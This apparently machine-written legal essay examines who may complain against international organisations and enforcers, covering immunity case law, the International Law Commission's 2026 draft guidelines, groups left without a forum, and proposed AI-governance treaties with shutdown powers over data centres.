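Critics of internal complaint bodies argue that they depend too much on the agency they review. Experience in Kosovo supports this criticism. UNMIK changed its panel's rules during a case that could have cost it a lot of money, and afterwards it could ignore the result. At Interpol, the General Secretariat controls the information the Commission needs and now also influences when the Commission can act.

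The Commission nevertheless rules for most people who ask for deletion. One reason may be that these rulings do Interpol little harm. The data come from a national police bureau, so the Commission is usually correcting a government's mistake, and deletion takes no money from Interpol's budget. UNMIK's panel, by contrast, had to tell the mission that its own police and camp administrators had broken the law and that the mission should pay. An internal body is probably least reliable when a complaint threatens its own agency's money or reputation. The Inspection Panel partly avoids this problem because it criticises the Bank's management but reports to the executive directors.

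Defenders of these bodies reply that nobody else has jurisdiction. Henquet explains that member states give organisations immunity from national courts to protect them from interference, and Interpol regards itself as not subject to any national law. Someone with a red notice against her can contest an arrest in the courts of the country that holds her, but those courts cannot delete the notice from Interpol's files, so even a flawed Commission is far better for her than nothing. The same was true of UNMIK's panel at the outset, because it could at least establish what had happened.

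This reply does not work for Frontex, which people can sue in Luxembourg. Elsewhere it justifies keeping an internal body, but it does not explain why the body has to be weak. Interpol's members agreed to make the Commission's decisions binding, and the anti-doping authorities gave jurisdiction to a tribunal that none of them runs alone. Other agencies could make similar changes to their own rules without giving up their immunity in national courts. They have some incentive to do so. McHenry and Kamara told Interpol's members that an effective remedy safeguards the organisation's immunity, presumably because judges are more willing to respect immunity when complainants can take their case elsewhere.

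The table compares the complaint routes. The Frontex row covers only the agency's internal procedure, and the two Kosovo panels have separate rows because their powers and results differed.

| Body | Who may file | Required connection | Can someone else file for them? | Does the outcome bind the agency? | Complaints and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpol's Commission | A person or entity | The data must concern the applicant | Yes, with authorisation | Yes | 2,586 admissible requests in 2024; about 60% of decided deletion cases went the applicant's way |
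| Frontex's internal procedure | A person | Directly affected by an operation | Yes, any party representing the person | No | 69 complaints in about four years to early 2021; 22 admissible |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | A group of at least two people | Actual or likely harm from the Bank's breach of its policies | Yes; foreign groups only exceptionally | No | More than 160 requests in thirty years; about a quarter investigated |
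| UNMIK's Advisory Panel | A person or group | Victim of a violation by UNMIK | Yes, a representative | No | 527 complaints; violations in most cases examined in substance; no compensation paid |
| EULEX's Review Panel | A person outside the mission's staff | Victim of a violation by EULEX | Yes, a representative | No | Roughly 200 complaints in its first decade; few violations found; no power to recommend compensation |
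| CAS, in doping cases | The athlete, sports bodies and anti-doping agencies on the Code's list | The athlete must be the subject of the decision; WADA needs no personal stake | A lawyer may act for a listed party; groups off the list cannot appeal | Yes | Roughly 900 cases of all kinds a year, a minority about doping |

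## Suing an international organisation in national courts

Almost anyone with a legal claim can sue in a national court. A fired employee or a pedestrian hit by a car does not need a government's support, as they might in other forums. But if the respondent is an international organisation, the judge will usually dismiss the claim, however strong it is, because the organisation is immune.

### Immunity and the duty that goes with it

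Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN, in every member state, the immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. Section 2 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN immune from "every form of legal process" unless it has expressly waived its immunity in a particular case. Most other organisations have similar protection under their own treaties or agreements with host states. Development banks are the main exception. Their treaties generally specify where people may sue them, according to a passage from *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) quoted in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (Oyarzábal, 2026).

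Immunity exists mainly to stop one member state from controlling a body that belongs to all of them. Without it, judges in the country where an organisation has its headquarters could freeze its accounts or order it to change a policy, and courts in different countries could give it contradictory orders. Oyarzábal points out that an organisation can still sue private parties in the courts that cannot hear their claims against it.

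An organisation may waive its immunity, but a claimant cannot make it do so. Under section 2 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a waiver never extends to enforcement, so a claimant who won a judgment against the UN still could not seize its property.

In return, section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other private-law disputes. These are roughly the disputes that two businesses or neighbours could have, such as over an unpaid invoice or a road accident. UN contracts usually provide for arbitration. In peacekeeping missions, boards of UN staff consider local people's claims for injury or damage. Since 1998 the General Assembly has limited compensation to US$50,000 per injury or death and generally required people to claim within six months.

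Section 29 does not specify who decides whether a dispute falls under private law. In practice, the UN decides. A government that disagrees can seek an ICJ opinion under section 30, but the injured person cannot.

### Waite and Kennedy

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked for years as computer programmers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. Outside companies employed them and hired them out to the agency. When the arrangement ended in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary work had made them its employees. The German courts upheld the agency's immunity, so the two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

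In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immunity served a legitimate purpose, but said that states could not escape their human rights obligations by transferring powers to an organisation. A material factor was whether the applicants had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The judges thought they did, since the two men could have gone to the European Space Agency's appeals board or claimed damages from the companies that had hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation.

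The Court was rather generous to Germany. The appeals board heard disputes with staff, and the agency denied that the men were staff. The judges answered that the board could have decided whether the men counted as staff. They therefore accepted the board as an alternative to the national courts, even though it might have refused to hear the men's case.

Some national courts have been stricter in making immunity depend on an adequate internal remedy. In 2005 France's highest civil court let a dismissed employee sue the African Development Bank because the bank had no staff tribunal when it dismissed him. In 2009 Belgium's highest court also denied immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation. It had an appeals commission, but the judges thought the commissioners too dependent on the organisation, which appointed them.

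### The mothers of Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" guarded by Dutch peacekeepers, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. In 2007 ten women who had lost relatives, and a foundation representing about 6,000 more survivors, sued the Netherlands and the UN in The Hague. The Dutch courts held that the UN was immune.

The relatives had a stronger argument than Waite and Kennedy, because the UN had provided no other forum for their claims. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless declared their complaint inadmissible. It held that the lack of an alternative forum did not automatically make immunity a violation of the right to a court, and that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide one. As in *Behrami*, the Court gave great weight to the UN's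 task of keeping the peace and thought national judges should not interfere with it.

The relatives also argued that immunity could not cover a failure to prevent genocide. The Court rejected this argument because immunity determines whether a court may hear a claim, however serious the alleged wrong.

The concern about interference is legitimate, because if a Dutch court could judge a Security Council operation, so could courts in states that opposed it. That is a reason to send such claims to an international body, but there was no such body to hear them. Together, the two judgments give the alternative-means test some force when an organisation dismisses an employee, but very little when people die during a peacekeeping operation.

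The claim against the Netherlands continued. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the losses suffered by the relatives of about 350 men who had taken refuge in the peacekeepers' compound. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping the Bosnian Serb forces if the Dutch soldiers had let them stay. The judgment gave nothing to the relatives of the thousands of other victims.

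### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010 near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the camp had polluted a tributary of the country's main river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people by the official count and made about 800,000 ill.

In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for some 5,000 victims, asking for compensation, clean water and a public apology. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission with one member chosen by the UN, one by the government and a chair chosen jointly, but nobody had set it up. In February 2013 the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" under section 29, because considering them would require a review of political and policy matters.

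The UN avoided its duty to provide a remedy by deciding that the Haitian victims' claims were not private-law claims. Its reasoning is hard to accept. How many soldiers to send to Haiti, and for how long, are political decisions, but careless disposal of sewage is an ordinary ground for a private lawsuit in many legal systems. Even if the classification was defensible, the UN alone decided how to classify claims against itself, and the victims could not appeal.

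They sued in New York in October 2013. In *Georges v. United Nations*, they argued mainly that the UN could claim immunity under section 2 only if it had met its duty under section 29. A federal appeals court rejected this in August 2016. Section 2 makes an exception only for an express waiver, and the judges found nothing in the convention that made immunity also depend on compliance with section 29. I think most treaty lawyers would agree that the judges read the text correctly, but their reading leaves people injured by the UN unable to enforce the promise meant to compensate them for its immunity. Haiti's government might have invoked section 30 on the plaintiffs' behalf, but it did not.

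Public pressure achieved slightly more. In the same month as the judgment, the UN acknowledged that it had been involved in the initial outbreak. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and announced a US$400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan depended on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small fraction of the money. The UN spent some of what they gave on community projects but did not compensate victims individually.

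### A power plant in Gujarat

Immunity can also depend on national law. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, agreed to lend US$450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Local farmers and fishermen complained that the plant had polluted their air and water and reduced their catches. The IFC's internal watchdog criticised the IFC's supervision of the project. The villagers were dissatisfied with the response and sued in Washington in 2015.

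Their case depended on a 1945 American statute that gives designated organisations "the same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments were almost completely immune in American courts in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over certain commercial activities. The IFC argued that the statute had fixed its immunity at the 1945 level, and the lower courts agreed.

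In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled for the villagers by seven votes to one. It held that international organisations' immunity changes with that of foreign governments, so the IFC, like them, could be sued over commercial activities. Justice Breyer dissented, fearing that lawsuits would hamper development lenders, much of whose work might count as commercial. The majority replied that an organisation's treaty could give it greater protection, as the 1946 convention does for the UN, and that a claim would still need a sufficient connection to the United States.

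The villagers' claim later failed for lack of that connection. In 2020 the trial judge found that the suit was essentially about how the plant was built and run in India, not about the IFC's decisions in Washington. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. The villagers won an important ruling on immunity but received no compensation, and no court decided whether the IFC had wronged them.

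A clause in the IFC's treaty allows people to sue the organisation in some national courts, but American judges had read the clause as covering mainly suits that help the IFC do business. A lender or supplier is therefore more likely to benefit from it than a fisherman. The commercial exception also favours claimants with business ties, since a contractor in Washington can more easily show a connection to the United States than someone living beside a project abroad.

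### The 2026 draft guidelines

The International Law Commission has tried to reconcile immunity with access to justice. In 2022 it began work on disputes involving international organisations, with August Reinisch, an Austrian law professor, as special rapporteur. Guidelines 7 to 12 cover disputes with private parties. In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026) explains how the drafting committee he chaired arrived at the guidelines in May 2026.

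Guideline 7 limits this part of the text to disputes between organisations and private parties. Under guideline 8, the two sides should settle them in good faith and by appropriate means, with due regard for any "disparity" between them. The drafters took that word from Judge Greenwood's criticism of the unequal procedure for staff disputes at the ICJ.

Guideline 9 is addressed to states and provides that an organisation's immunity "is to be respected" to protect its independent and effective functioning. The drafters removed "jurisdictional" before "immunity" so that the guideline would also cover the enforcement of judgments.

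Under Guideline 10, organisations are to try to settle their disputes with private parties and to provide appropriate ways of doing so. The guideline follows section 29 closely but also covers disputes outside private law, so the UN could not have avoided it by classifying the Haitian claims as political. But Fife describes a duty to provide for settlement, with no guarantee that a dispute will be settled. The guideline also does not make immunity conditional on fulfilling that duty, so the New York judges could still have dismissed *Georges*.

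Guideline 11 calls for wider access to courts or to reasonable alternatives, such as arbitration and administrative tribunals. An ombudsperson may also qualify. The chosen means must be effective and must not be arbitrary or amount to a denial of justice. Organisations do not have to waive their immunity or accept the jurisdiction of national courts. Guideline 12 applies the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights to courts, tribunals and other bodies that adjudicate disputes.

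The drafters took the minimum standard in guideline 11 from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, a case before the UN Human Rights Committee. According to Fife, the Committee stated that organisations had to provide reasonable alternative means of resolving labour disputes with their staff. One concern raised during the drafting was that access to justice in this field came mainly from European human rights law. The Committee's views are not binding, but they help to answer this concern because its reach extends well beyond Europe. However, the guidelines extend the principle from staff, who often have a tribunal already, to outsiders, who usually do not.

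### "Should" or "shall"

The drafters argued at length over whether immunity "should" or "shall" be respected. Reinisch had proposed "should". Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, wanted "shall" because he thought "should" weakened an obligation already found in many treaties. He also wanted the text to state that private parties' right of access to justice "shall be respected". Members who preferred "should" replied that guidelines are only recommendations. The compromise was "is to be respected", which was intended to be stronger than "should".

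The final text's choice of verbs is inconsistent but not arbitrary. Guideline 8 keeps "should" because organisations do not always have a duty to use a particular procedure. Guideline 10 uses "shall" for the duty to provide for settlement because its wording comes from binding treaties. Neither verb makes the guidelines binding, but the choice of verb could still influence a judge who has to decide whether an organisation's duty to provide a remedy is as firm as a state's duty to respect its immunity.

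For many complainants, cost will matter more than the wording of the guidelines. Oyarzábal warned that arbitration is too expensive for most workers and local communities, and that organisations often run the mediation schemes and appoint the claims boards meant as alternatives. He proposed adding accessibility to the procedural requirements, to take account of poverty, language and distance. Guideline 11 refers to making remedies more widely accessible, but the drafters left the list of requirements in guideline 12 unchanged.

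The International Law Commission adopted the full set of guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026 and the accompanying commentaries on 23 July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). First reading is provisional, and governments and organisations can normally comment before the Commission adopts a final version on second reading.

Several governments had already pressed for more attention to complainants when they discussed the earlier guidelines in 2024. Reinisch quotes Malaysia's warning that immunity "must not be used to obstruct access to justice" and Guatemala's view that immunity must never override access to justice and due process. Colombia asked for a balance between immunity and access to justice. Oyarzábal notes that others, including China, Argentina and the Nordic countries, were wary of singling out arbitration and courts. The General Assembly's legal committee began debating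 the Commission's 2026 report on 26 October, according to the Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

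## People and groups left without a forum

The International Law Commission wants organisations to make remedies more widely accessible to outsiders. For now, most routes require a complainant to meet a condition, such as having a particular nationality, having a government willing to take up her case, living in a state that has joined the relevant treaty, or being named in the measure she is challenging. Someone who fails one condition can often use another route. But some people have no forum, because they meet none of these conditions or fail the one required for a complaint against the enforcer that harmed them.

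### Stateless people and refugees

Diplomatic protection depends on nationality, so a stateless person traditionally has no government that can take up her claim. A claims commission of the United States and Mexico made this clear in *Dickson Car Wheel Company* (1931), according to a draft commentary published by the United Nations. Refugees usually keep their nationality, but the government entitled to claim for them is often the one they fled.

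Article 8 of the 2006 Articles on Diplomatic Protection would let the country of residence bring a claim instead, but it is unlikely to help someone without residence papers. It requires that country to have recognised the person's status if they are a refugee, and it rules out claims against the refugee's own country. The International Law Commission feared a flood of such claims, and thought that governments might accept fewer refugees if they expected to be asked to bring claims of this kind.

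Fabbricotti notes in *Diplomatic Protection* (2023) that the Commission itself presented Article 8 as new law, or "progressive development". A respondent state could therefore reject a claim brought under it.

Human rights courts accept complaints from people of any nationality or none, so a stateless woman in Antwerp can complain about Belgium to the European Court of Human Rights. Her position is much worse if an international organisation harms her directly, for example in a camp it runs, because the organisation is immune in the local courts and she has no government to negotiate with it for her. After the Gulf War, UN agencies filed claims for people who had no government to do so, but only because the Security Council had set up a scheme that allowed it.

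### People whose own government backs the enforcer

Nationality is of little use to a person whose own government proposed the measure against them, because that government is free to refuse them diplomatic protection. Changing nationality after the injury will not normally help.

The European Court of Human Rights provided a partial remedy in *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), which it summarises in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). After the fall of Islamic State, Kurdish forces held French women and their young children in camps in north-eastern Syria. France did not bring them home, and its courts declined jurisdiction when relatives challenged this.

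The relatives complained that France was leaving the women and children exposed to ill-treatment. The judges held that they had no jurisdiction over this complaint, because no rule of French or international law required France to act for its nationals abroad, and its ability to help them did not amount to control over them.

The Court did accept jurisdiction over a second complaint, about the right to enter one's own country, because of the circumstances of the case. The relatives had made several official requests. The women and children faced an immediate threat to their lives and could not leave without French help, and the Kurdish authorities were willing to hand them over. The judges found a violation because no independent body had checked France's refusals for arbitrariness. France had to reconsider them.

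The ruling helps a detainee whose captors would release her to her own government, but not a trader whose government supports the freezing order she wants it to contest. The trader needs either a complaint process she can use without any government's help, such as the UN Ombudsperson's, or a foreign state willing to sue over a duty owed to all.

### Residents of states that never joined

A treaty creates no rights or obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so access to human rights bodies depends heavily on where people live. Asia has no regional human rights court. China, India and the United States, home to almost two-fifths of the world's people, have not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee.

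A resident of one of these countries might try to complain to the European Court of Human Rights about a European government that helped to direct the enforcer. She would have to be within that government's jurisdiction, and *Duarte Agostinho* shows how difficult this is for someone living abroad.

Six young people living in Portugal sued their own country and more than thirty others over climate change. They argued that each government controlled emissions that affected their rights, so all of them should answer for the harm. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declared the whole case inadmissible because only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants, and they had not first taken their case to the Portuguese courts.

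Jurisdiction outside a state's borders generally requires control over the area where the applicant is, or over the applicant herself. The young applicants proposed a test of control over their "Convention interests" instead. The judges thought this would make governments answerable to almost anyone in the world and turn the Convention into a global climate treaty. They had held in earlier cases that a decision's effect on someone abroad was not enough to establish jurisdiction, and the applicants' EU citizenship did not change this.

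The judges said this left no gap because each state remains answerable for its own share of the harm. That is reasonable when everybody suffers from the same emissions, since a resident of Norway can bring a complaint against Norway, but it is less convincing when the harm falls entirely abroad. If a European government votes for a measure that closes a factory in Kenya, its own residents may have nothing to complain about, and the Kenyan workers are probably outside its jurisdiction.

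Other human rights bodies have used a wider test. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court accepted that people harmed across a border can fall within the jurisdiction of the state where the pollution starts, if that state controls the polluting activity and the activity caused the harm. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed this approach in *Sacchi* (2021), although it refused to hear the children's complaint because they had not tried national courts first. Rocha (2024), in *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts*, sees a gap in protection and a mismatch between the European judges' approach and that of these two bodies.

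### Peoples without a recognised state

A people without a recognised state cannot sue at the International Court of Justice and has no foreign ministry to represent it. Front Polisario, the independence movement of Western Sahara, was able to sue in the EU's courts instead.

Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony that has been on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories since the 1960s. Morocco controls most of it, and many Sahrawis have lived in exile in Algeria since the 1970s. Front Polisario declared a Sahrawi republic in 1976, but neither the EU nor any of its members recognises it.

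The Front Polisario movement first sued in 2012 over a trade agreement between the EU and Morocco. It won in the General Court but lost on appeal in 2016, because the Court of Justice read the agreement as not covering Western Sahara, which left the movement with nothing to contest. The EU and Morocco then expressly extended the tariff preferences to the territory, and in 2019 Front Polisario sued over the extension and a fisheries agreement.

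The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Front Polisario in both cases on 4 October 2024. Its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) on the trade agreement rejected the EU institutions' objection that the movement was not a legal person. The judges held that a movement trying to create a state's legal order need not first register under the law of an existing state. Front Polisario had sufficient legal existence to sue because it took part in the UN process on the territory's future and maintained legal relations abroad.

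They then considered how the agreement affected the people of Western Sahara, rather than the movement. The EU had to accept certificates of origin that Moroccan customs officers issued for goods from the territory, and it had no discretion to refuse the preference. This directly affected the people's rights over their land and resources. The people passed the *Plaumann* test because their right to self-determination over the territory distinguished them from everyone else.

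The European Commission thought it odd that an independence movement should have better access to the court than a regional government. In 2003 the court had ruled that the Netherlands Antilles was not individually concerned just because it had a general interest in its own prosperity. The judges distinguished that case because Front Polisario was defending the people's right to self-determination, not their economic interests.

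It was harder to decide whether Front Polisario could speak for the people. Lawyers Week's *CJEU Advocate General Ćapeta* summarises the advice of Tamara Ćapeta, who noted that the people had no official representative and that Front Polisario fought for only one of three possible outcomes of self-determination. The Commission added that nobody knew what proportion of the people the movement represented. The judges accepted that it was not the exclusive representative but relied on its role as a "privileged interlocutor" in the UN process.

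In *Western Sahara* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union also limited Front Polisario's influence over the result. The agreements needed the consent of the people of Western Sahara, but the EU had instead consulted the territory's current inhabitants, whether or not they belonged to that people. The Court held that judges can presume consent if an agreement imposes no obligations on the people and gives them a specific, substantial and verifiable benefit in proportion to the use of their resources. Front Polisario's objection alone would not defeat that presumption. These agreements offered no such benefit, so the Court upheld the annulment of both EU decisions. It kept the trade decision in force for another twelve months, and the fisheries decision had already expired.

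Verfassungsblog's *Taking Locus Standi of International Actors Seriously* (2024) welcomed the ruling as a broad reading of the rules on access, and *Furthering the Right to Self-Determination by EU Courts* expects it to have effects beyond Western Sahara. Those effects may be modest because the Court stressed the particular circumstances of the case, above all the UN's long involvement. Few other stateless peoples have a comparable UN process or an organisation with an accepted place in one. This route is also available only against the EU.

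### Workers, customers and patients

Suppose an enforcer orders a company to close a chemical plant. The company may be able to contest the order. Its employees lose their jobs and a hospital loses its supplier of a drug, but the order names neither the employees nor the patients.

In 1992 the European Commission approved Nestlé's takeover of the mineral water company Perrier, on condition that Nestlé sold some brands. Employees' representatives challenged the approval and tried to meet the *Plaumann* test. In 1995 the EU's judges held that the representatives were individually concerned, because the merger rules mentioned them, but not directly concerned, because any job losses would result from the companies' later decisions. The representatives could therefore sue only to protect their right to take part in the Commission's procedure, and they lost that claim.

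People harmed by sanctions against someone else have done better in national courts. The British Treasury restricted how the wives of men on the UN's al-Qaida list could draw and spend their social security benefits, although the women were not on the list. They sued in London, and the House of Lords referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *M and Others* (2010) that the asset freeze on their husbands did not cover these benefits. The wives could sue because a government department had imposed the restrictions on them directly.

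The Strasbourg test could also admit some bystanders. The European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) restates that an applicant need not have been the target of a measure if it affected her personally and directly. A patient who can no longer get her medicine would therefore have a better claim than a customer who has to pay more for paint, but either could complain only if a state had carried out the closure.

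### People not yet born

A person who does not yet exist cannot show that a measure has affected her. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights said that states' legal obligations under the Convention extend to people now alive within their jurisdiction. The judges acknowledged that future generations would probably bear a growing burden from present failures to limit climate change, and that they had no part in the decisions. The judges treated this as a further reason for courts to review climate policy, but did not recognise future generations as applicants.

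The Supreme Court of the Philippines went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), letting a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. The children already had standing, so including the unborn added little to their case. In a separate opinion in 2014, Justice Marvic Leonen warned against suing on behalf of future generations, because a judgment might bind people who could not choose their representative or make their own arguments. This risk is serious if a weak case fails, because the loss could damage a better case brought later.

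### The association and its members

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court took a different approach by letting an association bring a complaint on behalf of people who could not qualify alone. The association had more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. It sued together with four elderly women, arguing that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves were especially dangerous for older women.

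Climate change affects everyone, so the judges worried that too loose a test for victims would let anybody use the courts to change general policy. They also worried that under too strict a test, even obvious failures by a government might never reach a judge. They decided that an individual must face a high intensity of exposure to climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold they described as "especially high".

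The four women belonged to a vulnerable group, but this was not enough for any of them to bring a complaint. Three had submitted medical records and described their difficulties during heatwaves, but the judges saw no critical condition that available precautions could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about the heat.

The judges admitted the association's complaint under separate conditions. The association had to exist lawfully or have standing to act in the country, be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified and representative. The judges also considered its non-profit status, membership and governance. It did not have to show that any member would have qualified as a victim, and it won its case.

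The result is curious because the association represented people whom the same judges would not hear. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the judgment effectively excludes individuals. This exclusion can be defended on practical grounds, since one well-prepared case can settle a question that affects millions, and an elderly applicant may die before her own case ends. But someone who disagrees with every association in her country has almost no chance of being heard on climate policy.

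The requirement to be representative may also exclude some campaign groups. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a strict reading would keep out organisations such as Greenpeace that lack an ordinary membership structure, but the later *Greenpeace Nordic* judgment took a more flexible approach. The Court confined its new rule to climate change, so an association of workers from a closed plant cannot rely on it.

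### AI systems

No international court accepts complaints from AI systems, but legal writers have begun to consider whether such systems might one day hold rights and duties. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for AI systems as a radical option that might help fill gaps in liability. The paper also noted that developers might use an AI's legal personality to shield themselves from liability. A system that could own property and owe damages would presumably need a way to defend itself. *Front Polisario* shows that a court can hear an entity that no national law recognises as a person, but it is a weak precedent because the movement was defending a people whose rights international law already recognised. If an enforcer shuts down a firm's AI system, the firm can complain of its own loss under existing law.

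### Complaints in the public interest

Allowing complaints in the public interest could help most of these groups. A charity could file for stateless people in a camp or for patients who have lost their medicine, without anyone having to show a special injury. It could also object when an enforcer is too lenient, since those who benefit from the leniency will not complain. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights recognised that associations are sometimes people's only means of defending their interests against complex decisions, because such cases need money, expertise and coordination.

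Letting a charity complain on victims' behalf helps only if the body hearing the complaint has jurisdiction over the respondent. A charity has no more power than a victim to bring the UN before a national court.

The Convention still generally bars public-interest complaints, but many national systems allow them. In Portugal a person with no direct interest in the matter can ask a court to order the authorities to protect the environment. In *Duarte Agostinho* the European Court of Human Rights counted this among the remedies that Portuguese law offered the young applicants, who had used none of them.

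Opponents fear that a court would receive too many cases. The fear has some basis in Strasbourg, where hundreds of millions of people could complain about a general policy. But the number of possible complainants is a poor guide to the number of cases, because most people do not sue over wrongs that have not harmed them. One case by an association can also replace thousands of individual ones. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights does not require complainants to be victims and has received only a few hundred cases, but this proves little because so few states let individuals bring cases there.

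Strategic litigation, in which campaigners use a case to change policy, raises a different concern. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Ireland argued that the applicants wanted to bypass the democratic process, and Norway denied that the Court's role was to supervise "society-wide policy decisions". Judge Eicke, who dissented, pointed out that Swiss voters had rejected a new climate law in a 2021 referendum. He also doubted that the Court had the expertise for such cases, noting that 21 specialists had reviewed an earlier Swiss emissions report under the UN climate treaty.

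These are strong arguments against letting judges write climate policy. They are weaker when the respondent is an international enforcer, because the people it affects cannot vote it out. A campaigner's motives also do not show whether the enforcer exceeded its powers. The danger is much greater when a complaint asks judges to choose a better policy than when it asks them to apply a limit already in the enforcer's founding treaty.

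The objection to self-appointed representatives is harder to answer. An organisation may pursue its donors' priorities, turn down a settlement the victims would have accepted, or lose a case they would have argued differently. Interpol's Commission and the UN Ombudsperson avoid these problems by requiring the person concerned to file or authorise the request. That makes sense when an enforcer has named someone who can be reached, but it would exclude people in hiding or secret detention, and groups too large to consult.

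South Africa's courts deal with the problem case by case. The constitution lets anyone acting in the public interest complain of a violation of its bill of rights, but they must show that they are genuinely doing so. Judges consider whether someone else could reasonably bring the challenge, how many people the ruling would affect, and whether those people have had a chance to give their views. In 2004 the Constitutional Court let Lawyers for Human Rights contest the detention of foreigners at ports of entry. The detainees were vulnerable and often left the country quickly, so few could have brought the case themselves.

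India's Supreme Court became concerned about abuse after decades of generous access. In *Balwant Singh Chaufal* (2010), it told judges to check a petitioner's credentials before accepting a petition, and to make sure the petition appeared accurate and was not motivated by private gain. It also told them to prioritize urgent and serious matters and to order people who file frivolous petitions to pay costs.

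European states rely more on fixed conditions for associations. A 2013 study cited in *KlimaSeniorinnen* found that EU states variously required a relevant purpose in the association's statutes, a record of activity, a link to the area, a minimum number of members or years in existence, a democratic structure, or non-profit status. By 2019, 13 of the 28 EU states allowed broad access in environmental cases. The Netherlands had passed a law to restrict such access, and Britain was planning to do the same.

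Fixed conditions are predictable and keep out groups formed recently to bring a single lawsuit. They also favour established organisations in wealthy countries over new groups, such as a committee of refugees or laid-off workers. The South African approach would probably serve such a committee better, because judges can ask whether it is acting in good faith and whether anyone else is likely to file.

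## Whose complaints a guardian AI's review body should hear

No treaty provides for a guardian AI, a hypothetical AI with authority to enforce a few worldwide rules. The closest published designs are three draft treaties, dating from 2023 to 2025, that aim to stop anyone from building dangerously powerful AI. People would enforce these treaties, but with similar powers, including the power to shut down data centres. Under all three drafts, only governments can start a dispute.

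### Draft treaties on dangerous AI

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some AI models already exceeded in 2025. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility, where a Coalition Technical Body could monitor it.

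These powers could put a private firm out of business. If the Technical Body could not verify what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The draft also suggests fitting chips with a mechanism that would let the coalition's Executive Council disable them remotely. A training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

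Under Article XI, any member government can raise a concern about another member's conduct. The other government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining government can ask the Executive Council to decide. The Council can then order closer monitoring, make the offending state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The respondent in this procedure is always a member state, so a government that thinks the Technical Body itself has made a mistake cannot use it to complain. The Council's impartiality is also doubtful. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. Suppose an American inspector refuses to let a French university train a model. France could raise a concern about the United States, but the Council could not find a violation unless the United States agreed. MIRI's *Summary*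 describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" and says it may never have other members. The Council could be neutral only in disputes that involve neither the United States nor China.

Private parties have smaller roles. Researchers and organisations may ask which research the agreement restricts and request changes to those limits. People who report violations get protection from retaliation and, if they need it, asylum. But the draft's examples of what they might report, such as concealed chips and prohibited training, all concern people who break the rules. An engineer who believes the Technical Body has closed a lawful facility could write to the Body, but nobody would have to rule on her complaint.

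A closely related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a larger Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect ten more. The Executive Council would decide most matters by majority, so no government could block a finding against itself on its own.

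Under the draft too, only member governments can raise concerns, and only about one another. The one exception is an appeal against the agency for taking too long to review a planned training run. Only the government can bring this appeal, not the firm or university waiting for an answer.

Both drafts also let members act against outsiders. Under Article XII, a member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target's country has joined. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The acting state must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical", and the Executive Council reviews each action. Another member can complain of misuse, but a non-member that has been attacked cannot. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state that withdraws from the treaty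 can still face Protective Actions but loses the right to complain about them.

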